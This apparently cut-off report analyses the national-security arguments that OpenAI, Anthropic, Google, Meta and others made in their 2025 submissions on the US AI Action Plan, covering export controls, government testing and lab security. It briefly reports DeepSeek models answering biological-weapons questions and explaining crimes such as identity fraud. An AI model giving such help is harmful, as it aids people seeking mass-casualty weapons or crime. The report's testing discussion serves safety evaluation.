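# How frontier AI companies argue from national security, and whether they would accept government secrecy

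## What did the White House ask in 2025, and what is a national-security argument about AI?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with its research arm Google DeepMind. In Washington these companies often argue from national security, meaning that they defend a policy by saying it would protect the country against hostile states, above all China, or against other grave threats such as biological weapons. They have used this argument to seek government help in protecting their models from theft, both tighter and looser controls on chip exports, and relief from regulation. But a government persuaded that AI is vital to its defence may want a say in what the labs publish, whom they hire and who may use their models.

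In March 2025, the labs set out their case at length in comments to the White House, which had just revoked the previous administration's AI policy and wanted a new one.

### The request for comments

On 23 January 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, a written instruction to federal agencies published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order gave the president's science adviser, special adviser for AI and crypto, and national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan for reaching that goal. They also had to review everything the agencies had done under Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked on his first day in office, and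 identify anything that hindered that goal.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, then invited public comments. The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on OSTP's behalf on 6 February. The request limited comments to fifteen pages, set a deadline of 15 March, and listed about twenty possible topics, including energy, chips, education, national security and export controls.

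The wording of the request favored some answers. Officials wrote that Biden's order had "hampered" private innovation and that the new plan would spare companies needless requirements. Lynne Parker, then OSTP's principal deputy director, described the plan in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) as a first step towards "securing and advancing American AI dominance". A company that called for dominance and light regulation was therefore using the government's own terms, so the replies are weak evidence of what executives privately believed about the danger from China. They are better evidence of what the companies wanted done, because the request left that open.

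Each commenter also had to declare that the document was fit for public release and contained no confidential or proprietary information. A lab that knew of an attempt to steal its models would have had to leave out the details or give them to officials another way.

The final official count is 10,068 responses, after staff removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. They are posted on the page *Comments Received in Response to* the request, run by NITRD, the federal office for coordinating computing research. Early reports repeated the figure of 8,755 from the law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). That figure matches the Federal Register count of "more than 8,700" on 18 March, cited in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Officials had not yet reviewed the comments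 at that time. In April the White House (2025) gave the number as "over 10,000".

Companies wrote very few of the comments. IAPP analysts reviewed them for *AI in every home* and found about 755 from organisations and academics and more than 9,000 from individuals. Nearly all of the individuals were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work.

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six months to the day after the order. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the plan to OSTP's director Michael Kratsios, the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. The plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The introduction on the White House's web page for *America's AI Action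 Plan* begins with a "race to achieve global dominance", and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, observed that the administration treated winning that race as the foundation of American security. The plan was only advisory, as IAPP pointed out, but the three executive orders that Trump issued alongside it, on data-centre permits, AI exports and "woke" AI in government, bound the agencies.

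### The companies and what they sell

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges businesses to use its models. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, mostly to businesses. Google earns most of its money from advertising, but it also builds the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power.

Several other companies have a stake in the same policies. Nvidia sells most of the chips that labs use to train and run models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out data centres full of these chips. Meta makes most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and has made many of its models free for anyone to download.

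### Weights, export controls and the diffusion rule

Training produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described them in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) as parameters that make some of a model's operations count more heavily than others. The weights matter for policy because anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid to train it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on guarded computers and sell access over the internet; such models are called "closed". The developer of an "open-weight" model posts the file for anyone to download and modify, and cannot take it back afterwards.

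Export controls are rules that restrict the sale or transfer of chips, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries and persons. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to send one abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules. Sharing knowledge within the United States can also legally count as an export, for example when an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague.

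When the labs wrote their comments, the export control on everybody's mind was the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had released on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) is a clear guide to how it worked. The rule sorted the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips essentially without limit.
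- Most other countries, including India and many NATO members, faced a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.
- Adversaries such as China stayed where earlier controls had put them, with almost no legal access.

The limits on middle-tier countries were quite flexible. According to the Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a country that signed an agreement with Washington could double its cap to 100,000 chips. A local company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years, outside the cap. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count toward the cap. Big American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier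 country.

The rule also put closed model weights under export control for the first time, above a threshold that no model then reached.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, so in March the government still had time to change or repeal the rule. Anthropic pressed for stricter chip controls, Google for lighter burdens on American firms and OpenAI for revised tiers, according to the summary of their comments in the American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. A year later, GAO found the text still in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced. Commerce finally removed most of it, including the control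 on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Preemption and CAISI

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. American states had begun to regulate AI while Congress had passed no general law on it, and one AI company quoted by Mintz counted 781 state AI bills in the early months of 2025. The national-security argument for preemption is that defence is a federal job, so if the most capable models are a defence matter, the states have less business regulating them. Trump made a similar argument in December 2025, when he issued an executive order against state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the value of AI leadership to "national and economic security".

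CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Biden's officials founded it as the AI Safety Institute, the name the labs used in their March 2025 comments. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, gave it jobs that included checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

### The parts of the argument

A national-security argument about AI has four parts: a threat, an asset to protect, a remedy, and someone who must act. People often leave one unstated, usually the asset.

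Biden's officials spelled out all four parts of their argument for the diffusion rule. The threat was that hostile states would use American AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and watch their own populations. The assets were advanced chips and the weights of the best closed models. The remedy was licences, caps and security standards, which the Commerce Department had to impose.

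Nvidia and Oracle also made a strategic argument against the rule, which Carnegie reported alongside their commercial one. They feared that countries in the middle tier, tired of American paperwork, would buy from Huawei instead. In this argument China is still the threat, but the asset to protect is America's share of the world market, and the remedy is for the Commerce Department to stop interfering with exports. Biden's officials answered that Huawei did not seem to have equipped a single data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and that China was still smuggling in Western ones for its own use. Agreeing that China is a threat doesn't settle this dispute, because it is about what Chinese factories could supply, which can change from year to year.

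When a national-security argument is about protecting a lead over China, the proposed remedy needs closer checking than when the argument is about protecting an object such as model weights. Weights can be stolen, and better security makes that harder. But nearly anything that makes an American lab faster or richer will protect a lead a little, so many remedies fit the argument. Just Security's overview of the comments reported one such argument, OpenAI's claim that the freedom to train on copyrighted work is a "matter of national security". A group of Hollywood actors, writers and directors replied that the companies could get the same material by negotiating licences, as other industries do. They disputed only the remedy. The lead may be worth protecting, but training on copyrighted work without licences may be an unnecessary way to protect it.

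### Security and secrecy

Lab security means stopping outsiders or insiders from stealing or sabotaging weights, code and research methods. Secrecy means keeping findings, capabilities or whole models from the public. A lab can have excellent security and very little secrecy. It can publish its research, describe what its models can do and sell access to anyone, as long as nobody steals the weights. The two are easy to confuse because both involve restricting access.

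The diffusion rule was based on this difference. It set security standards for storing the weights of powerful closed models, but left every developer free to publish open weights. The threshold for control was to rise automatically as open models improved, which makes sense because protecting a closed model's weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model.

The line between security and secrecy is harder to draw for research methods. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the Action Plan's attention to security at the labs, and repeated former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that the labs could not yet protect their weights or their "algorithmic secrets" from China. Weights are enormous files stored on known machines, but an algorithmic secret may be an idea that someone can explain in one conversation. The only way to keep such an idea from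 a foreign rival is to stop people from talking and publishing, so strong security becomes secrecy.

It also matters whether the company or the government decides what stays secret. Labs keep many secrets by choice. In its 2025 comments, Google opposed rules that would force it to disclose details of its models, and warned, in a passage quoted by Just Security, that such disclosure "could provide a roadmap" for people trying to get around safeguards. State-imposed secrecy takes the choice away from the company, by law or by pressure. A lab might consistently resist both forced disclosure and forced silence, since in each case an official would decide what it says.

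Secrecy of the imposed kind can take several forms:

- Security clearances. A clearance is government permission for a person to see classified information, and a facility clearance is the equivalent for a company site. Clearances go almost only to US citizens, which would hurt in a field that hires worldwide; Google used part of its 2025 comments to ask for easier recruitment of foreign experts.
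- Prepublication review. Researchers show a paper to a government body before they publish it, so that the body can object. The review may be voluntary on paper and still hard to refuse.
- Limits on release. The government delays or forbids the launch of a model, or the posting of its weights. In the Action Plan the administration took the opposite line and called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".
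- Limits on access. The model or the computing power exists and people know about it, but only approved customers may use it.

Limits on access are the closest to ordinary export control, and by late 2026 the difference was shrinking. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its November rule would bring remote use of advanced chips into line with the existing limits on shipping them. A Chinese company can use American chips without taking delivery of them by renting time on them in a third country's data centre. Supplying that data centre with chips now requires a licence above a certain amount of computing power.

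## How did each company describe the threat in its 2025 submission?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all told the White House in March 2025 that America led the world in AI and could lose its lead. OpenAI wrote mostly about the threat from the Chinese Communist Party, Anthropic about weapons and theft, and Google about regulation and a shortage of electricity.

### The dangers

OpenAI described a contest between two political systems. In the company's submission of 13 March, its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), contrasted "democratic AI" with the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party, which he described as determined to overtake America by 2030. He defined democratic AI as AI that develops in a free market, that developers and users are free to direct in exchange for following safety standards, and that does not help governments amass power and control their citizens.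 Lehane used these principles to decide which foreign countries should have easy access to American chips. He proposed no similar test for American agencies, although he wanted them to use much more AI.

He then listed four Chinese advantages. As a one-party state, China can quickly assemble data, energy, engineers and money. It can also press other countries to adopt Chinese models through the Belt and Road initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad. The other two advantages come from laws in democratic countries. State AI rules are easier to enforce against American firms than Chinese ones, and Chinese developers would probably ignore copyright limits. An AI company might well want to change these laws even if China had no AI industry.

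Anthropic (2025) had filed a week earlier, on 6 March, and was more worried about what the models would be able to do. It expected dramatic advances within two to four years, including in skills useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, according to the company's own tests and voluntary exercises with the American and British government AI institutes. Anthropic also feared that foreign spies would steal models. A stolen model would give their country the product of chips that export controls had kept out, so the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage the whole system of controls.

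These dangers are easier to investigate than the threat OpenAI described. Biologists can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and security staff can test how hard it is to break into a data centre. It is much harder to measure how far a state law would shrink the American lead.

Google was the least alarmed of the three. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), also dated 13 March, complained that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does. It called a possible lack of new energy supply the main near-term constraint on building AI infrastructure. It also warned about state laws, foreign rules that hold back American firms, and export controls that burden American cloud companies. China appears by name only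 in a passage on patents, where Google worried that foreign owners of wrongly granted patents could block American developers. Google accepted that the most capable models might threaten national security and wanted officials to study the problem, but little else in its argument depends on how serious that threat is.

The companies also made a joint submission through the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit that develops safety practices. When it filed on 14 March, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum wrote mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and mentioned neither China nor a race. Misuse was thus the danger that the six rivals could agree on in public, yet most of them seem to have said little about it in their own submissions. For *What Does America Think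 the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions of 721 organisations. It found that frontier developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement and to avoid evidence of risks.

The political mood probably contributed to this. A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The technology newsletter Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compared Anthropic to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter, because the company presented AI risks to the administration as matters of national security. The comparison fairly describes Anthropic's wording, but biological weapons are a national-security problem under any administration, so the company was using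 the term in close to its usual sense.

### What the companies wanted to protect

OpenAI wanted to protect the American lead in AI, which Lehane called "not wide" and narrowing. But that lead can shrink for reasons that no American policy controls. Lehane reported that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every year. If the cost of building it falls at anything like that rate, competitors will usually be close behind the leader, whether or not states pass new laws.

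Anthropic was more concerned with the models, and it gave a date by which they would need much stronger protection. It expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. By its definition, a powerful system could:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
- use all the software and online tools that a person doing digital work can use;
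- work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, and ask for clarification when it needed to;
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic compared such a system to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It asked for help from the intelligence agencies and for tighter export controls largely because of systems that nobody had built yet, so much of its case depended on its forecast of when they would arrive. An official who expected them in 2040 could reasonably have postponed most of what it requested. Anthropic said it based the date on current research trajectories and referred readers to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it included no calculation that an official could check.

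Anthropic also urged the government to treat the technology as a "critical national asset". That phrase invites government involvement, because governments guard and inspect the assets they consider critical, and sometimes take control of them. Anthropic did not say how far this should go, but it seemed comfortable with some involvement. It wanted the administration to encourage AI companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, whereas Google opposed broad disclosure rules.

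Meta wanted to protect the worldwide use of American open models. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), quotes the company as calling open-source AI "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership". Meta feared that if Washington put export controls on freely downloadable weights, developers abroad would build on Chinese models instead. Meta did not mention, as Platformer pointed out, that researchers had already used its Llama models to build applications for the Chinese military. This is a real drawback of openness, but it shrinks as China's own open models improve, because the Chinese military can then use those.

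Meta has kept making this argument while switching between closed and open models. The Next Web (2026) reported in July 2026 that Meta's newest flagship model, Muse Spark, was closed. By then, Meta and Microsoft favoured open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic favoured tighter controls on the most capable systems. In 2025 Lehane had called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said that America needed both. In August 2026 Meta returned to open models with the Glimmer series, which it had trained with help from Muse Spark. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg again cited competition with China and asked for policies that would reduce American developers' disadvantages in areas such as training data.

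Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to government agencies, paid more attention to the government's own abilities. According to Carvão and colleagues, Microsoft wrote of emerging threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and wanted defence and intelligence agencies to make full use of American models. Amazon argued that leadership in defence required steady investment in AI infrastructure for classified work. Both companies also wanted more electricity for data centres, the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

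Elon Musk's company xAI does not seem to have filed a major submission. Carvão and colleagues at Harvard list sixteen large technology firms that did, and xAI is not among them. It was also not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. This evidence is indirect, because the Harvard researchers pooled 249 comments from all other technology companies and their investors, and named only a few of the commenters.

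### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good as several American ones, and let anyone download the weights. Two months later OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each used it as evidence for a different policy.

Lehane wrote that R1 mattered less for its abilities than for what it showed about the competition. He argued that America's lead was small and shrinking, so the country could not risk state laws that slowed its labs or copyright rules that kept them from training on protected work. His argument is weak where it connects the small lead to state laws, because the 781 state AI bills he complained about were proposals introduced in 2025 and can't have helped DeepSeek catch up by January. They might have slowed American labs later, but Lehane didn't estimate by how much.

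He also used R1 to argue against Chinese models in general, warning that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data on demand. He compared DeepSeek to the telecoms company Huawei, and suggested that data centres in friendly countries should have to avoid Chinese equipment and models that create such risks. The worry about data makes sense for people who use DeepSeek's own app or website, but not for a company that downloads R1 and runs it on its own machines, because that company doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data. Hidden manipulation could still be a problem there, since it would come with the weights.

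Anthropic gave R1 questions about making biological weapons. The model answered most of them, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. The company concluded that the government needed to be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or American.

This argument is more direct than OpenAI's, but Anthropic published little evidence for it. It did not report how many questions it had asked, what they covered or how American models had done on the same test. It also conceded that R1 had no abilities that mattered directly for national security. The tests showed that R1 would answer the questions, but the answers are dangerous only if they are good enough to help. Anthropic was mainly worried about later models, which might answer as readily as R1 and draw on much more knowledge.

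OpenAI had also noticed that DeepSeek's models were more willing to help with harmful requests. Lehane wrote that they more readily explained how to commit crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and he thought this reflected the Communist Party's attitude to American property rights. A more mundane explanation is that DeepSeek had put less work into training its models to refuse. Anthropic's result fits this explanation better, since the Party has no obvious interest in helping strangers make biological weapons.

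In a passage that Platformer published, Meta warned that export controls on open models would allow "Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard". Google did not mention DeepSeek in its submission.

Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, accused OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. There is good evidence for this. Lehane wrote that his proposals came from OpenAI's existing Economic Blueprint, except for the copyright section, which updated it. Meta had made its case two months before R1 came out, when Clegg (2024), its president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Much the same is true of Anthropic, which cited its own essay, *The case for targeted regulation*, to support compulsory testing.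 If R1 confirmed what all three companies already believed, their appeals to it give an outsider little reason to prefer one policy over another.

### Who should test the models

The companies agreed more about government testing than their arguments about R1 suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum all wanted federal experts to be able to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The three companies wanted the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, to lead.

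Anthropic had the most detailed plan. It asked the administration to keep the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute and build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with Anthropic and other companies. The department's standards agency, NIST, would develop national-security tests with the labs after consulting the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The government would also need classified computing facilities to run the tests and a team that understood both AI and national security.

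Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as an advocate of mandatory testing, but they also quote its condition that developers should have to test their systems "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks. Anthropic added that the government first had to build the capacity to produce such evidence. The weakness in this order is that, until a requirement exists, the government depends on labs to volunteer their unreleased models, and the lab with the most worrying model may have the strongest reason not to volunteer it.

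OpenAI wanted testing to remain "purely voluntary". In return, companies that took part would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state rules on frontier models. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that most of the top labs, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for much of this testing under Biden. The government would therefore have given companies new legal protection in exchange for testing that they had largely been doing anyway. Meyer also recalled that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation only a year or two before.

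Google proposed voluntary tests too, along with an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer whose model had abilities that mattered for national security would work with its own government on a narrow set of assessments, and other countries would accept the results. American officials would keep control of sensitive testing, and Google would not have to repeat the tests in every country where it sells its models.

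The Frontier Model Forum asked for voluntary tests before and after release, and for test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. It added that more testing capacity would help the government understand how others might use foreign models. Testing could have helped American officials only to understand R1, because they could not examine the model until DeepSeek had posted the weights, and by then nobody could withdraw them.

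### Government and military customers

All the companies wanted the government to use more AI, and several wrote specifically about military and intelligence use. Lehane argued that China was making progress towards ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military, while US federal employees, especially those in national security, could hardly use the technology. He gave no source or figures for his claim about China.

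Lehane complained that approval under FedRAMP, which a cloud service usually needs before federal agencies can use it, took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for a normal commercial review. He wanted a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, which could include American incorporation, a facility clearance and a model of their own in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. He also wanted agencies to be allowed to test new tools on real data before full approval, which could give them access about a year earlier.

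OpenAI also offered to work on secret projects. Lehane proposed that the government pay for custom models, trained on classified data, for tasks that have no commercial market, such as analysing geospatial intelligence or classified nuclear work. The agencies would probably have to keep the models' weights on their own premises. The labs would need facility clearances, which could take a year or longer, and Lehane asked officials to speed them up. OpenAI was therefore asking to join the government's system of secrecy for this work, but that does not mean it would have accepted the same rules for ChatGPT or its general research.

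Anthropic's request was broader. It wanted the administration to identify every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add suitable AI systems to that work, which would amount to an AI assistant for every government worker. It also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use all their existing legal powers to speed up AI research, development and purchasing. It proposed that a joint working group of the Pentagon and the office of the director of national intelligence recommend faster buying rules that kept strict security and reliability standards. Anthropic also encouraged the White House to use Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and the risk-management framework that came with it.

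Google likewise included defence and intelligence agencies in its call for faster purchasing. It recommended that they use several cloud providers and models, choosing the best match for each mission. It also asked the government to preserve its existing guidelines on risky uses of AI, including restrictions on some uses in national security. OpenAI's submission contains no similar request.

PYMNTS reported that Meta urged agencies to use open models wherever possible, arguing that they were more secure, easier to customise and better suited to national security. Amazon wanted agencies to move from their own older data centres to the cloud. Carvão and colleagues found that Amazon also promoted its Top Secret Cloud by name, while Microsoft pointed to its investment in classified cloud infrastructure.

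After the White House published the Action Plan in July, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected the company's submission. It welcomed the parts on federal adoption and safety testing, and repeated its call for strict export controls and transparency standards in AI development.

### The arguments side by side

| Company or group | Threat | Asset | Remedy |
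|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Communist Party determined to overtake America by 2030, with help from Western state and copyright laws | A narrow and shrinking lead for "democratic AI" | Relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, wider exports to friendly countries, voluntary testing, faster government purchasing |
| Anthropic | Biological and cyber misuse; theft of models by foreign states | Frontier models and the chips behind them, as a "critical national asset" | Government testing, tighter chip controls, better lab security, AI throughout the government |
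| Google | Misguided regulation at home and abroad; too little electricity | America's lead and its companies' access to world markets | More energy, one federal framework, lighter export rules, voluntary "home government" tests, faster government purchasing |
| Meta | Chinese open models that become the world standard | Worldwide use of American open models | No export controls on open weights, relief from state laws, open models in federal agencies |
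| Microsoft | China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | American leadership and the government's own abilities | AI for defence and intelligence agencies, a stronger electricity grid, a well-funded NIST |
| Amazon | Loss of American leadership, including in defence | Computing infrastructure, including for classified work | More power plants and transmission lines, federal use of AI and the cloud |
| Frontier Model Forum | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks | National security and public safety | Research on testing, voluntary government tests, cooperation with foreign institutes |

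## What help with security did the labs ask for, and what did they get?

In March 2025 the labs wanted the government to help them protect their models, but they hardly asked it to require them to. The White House included some of that help in the Action Plan, and reserved its strictest standards for data centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. By June 2026 Anthropic was proposing binding security rules for itself and its largest rivals.

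### The argument from theft

Anthropic based its case for security help on the export controls. The controls deny a country chips it could use to train a model. If that country steals a trained model instead, it gets around the controls, and a single theft could undo much of what they achieve.

Chip controls also make theft more tempting. Anthropic pointed out that the best models were already worth billions of dollars, and that a country that cannot buy the chips has a second reason to steal the models trained on them. If so, tightening the controls without improving security at the labs would partly defeat their purpose.

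A single theft may do less damage than that, because a thief still needs chips to run the model. When Anthropic objected in July 2025 to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, it argued that the newest reasoning models do better the more computing power they have while working on a task. So a country short of chips would get less out of a stolen model than the lab that trained it. It might still have enough chips to use the model for a few important jobs, such as looking for flaws in another country's networks.

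A stolen model also becomes outdated. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino estimate that China's AI developers are about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. On that estimate, China could build the equivalent of a stolen new American model itself within a year. Those months could matter a great deal if the model finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos Preview model to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Even so, the labs would have to protect every new model from theft, and each success would delay China by only months.

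Stealing research methods may do more lasting damage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer who keeps up needs only an eighth of the computing power for the same performance after two years. A rival who steals the methods can make better use of scarce chips in every later model. The rival still needs some chips, data and good engineers, so stolen methods would most help a country that already has a strong AI industry.

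### The requests of March 2025

Anthropic made the most requests. It wanted classified and unclassified channels for the labs and the intelligence agencies to share warnings about hacking and malicious use of models. It compared these to the information-sharing centres that already exist for critical infrastructure. It also wanted the agencies to treat foreign AI projects as a top intelligence priority, and to work with the labs and the Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) to monitor them. Lab employees would need security clearances for some of this work, and Anthropic asked the government to grant them faster.

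Two requests concerned the standards agency NIST. One was for new cyber and physical security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models, and the other was for standards for confidential computing. Computers usually encrypt data in storage and in transit but decrypt it for processing, when an intruder with deep access to the machine can copy it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data encrypted during processing too. This matters for model weights because a popular model is in use all day, and its weights would otherwise be decrypted all that time.

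Anthropic also suggested that agencies require better security in the AI systems they buy. It wanted the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence to study what stricter requirements might suit "highly agentic" models, those that can do a lot on their own.

Nearly all of this would help the labs without binding them. A lab can ignore a warning from an intelligence agency, and NIST standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The purchasing rules would bind only companies that wanted government business. The study might have led to binding rules, but Anthropic didn't propose any. The main exception was Anthropic's request for export restrictions on certain weights, which would have limited where a lab could send them. Anthropic was concerned partly because labs might move abroad for cheap electricity, which it warned would expose their weights to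 theft or to pressure from foreign governments.

OpenAI wanted classified intelligence too, and Lehane gave economic espionage by China as an example of what it should cover. Companies that shared their own information would get strong protection for it in return. Lehane wanted faster facility clearances mainly so that labs could start building custom models for the government sooner. Anthropic wanted personal clearances so that its people could cooperate with the agencies on threats.

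Lehane's toughest security requirements were for data centres in friendly countries. Besides avoiding Chinese equipment, their operators might have to:

- refuse to work with the military and intelligence services of China and other countries in the bottom tier;
- stay under the control of companies based in top-tier countries;
- follow regularly updated rules on cybersecurity, model weights and staff.

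He did not propose making the same rules compulsory for OpenAI's own sites at home, but he did suggest that America and its allies agree on some common standards for protecting data centres.

Google asked for more sharing of threat information, and for joint research with the government on data-centre security, chip security and confidential computing. It also wanted the Commerce Department to develop guidelines for security protocols. The Frontier Model Forum wanted the national-security agencies to coordinate better and share more information, since they have intelligence on weapons that nobody outside government has. Neither Google nor the Forum asked for security clearances.

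### How secure are the labs?

Most discussions of this use a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels, and a lab reaches a level when it can probably stop the corresponding kind of attacker. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the RAND team mapped 38 separate ways of getting at the weights. The later RAND report reproduces the definitions of the attackers:

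| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
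| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year, with state support | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for the argument from theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the most capable states can run an operation of the fourth kind more than 100 times a year. A foreign service could therefore steal from a lab at level 3 even if it considered the lab a fairly ordinary target.

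The labs do not publish their security levels, so the available figures are informed guesses. In the talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, Thiergart thought that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few might have started on parts of level 4. The 2026 newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. Rosen and Covino don't give a level, but they think most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

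Some known incidents required far less capability than a foreign intelligence service has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the same day that Anthropic opened the model to selected organisations. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut the users off, but Anthropic had considered this model too dangerous to release to the public.

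In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, and it names no RAND security level. Its engineers had prototyped how the company would work under extreme security, with systems cut off from outside networks, mostly to find out how much this would reduce productivity. They had done less on the physical security this would also require.

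In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It wants to complete most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027. But it also thinks AI systems could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, including those working on AI, as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, Anthropic will have models that are far more worth stealing several months before it finishes most of those improvements.

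Other companies have also made promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the voluntary policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and lists weight security as a shared element. A company can change such a policy when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic moved the deadline for its isolation experiments from May to September 2026 because it wanted the same staff to work on more ordinary improvements first. That may well have been the right decision, but nobody outside the company had a say in it.

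### What the Action Plan adopted

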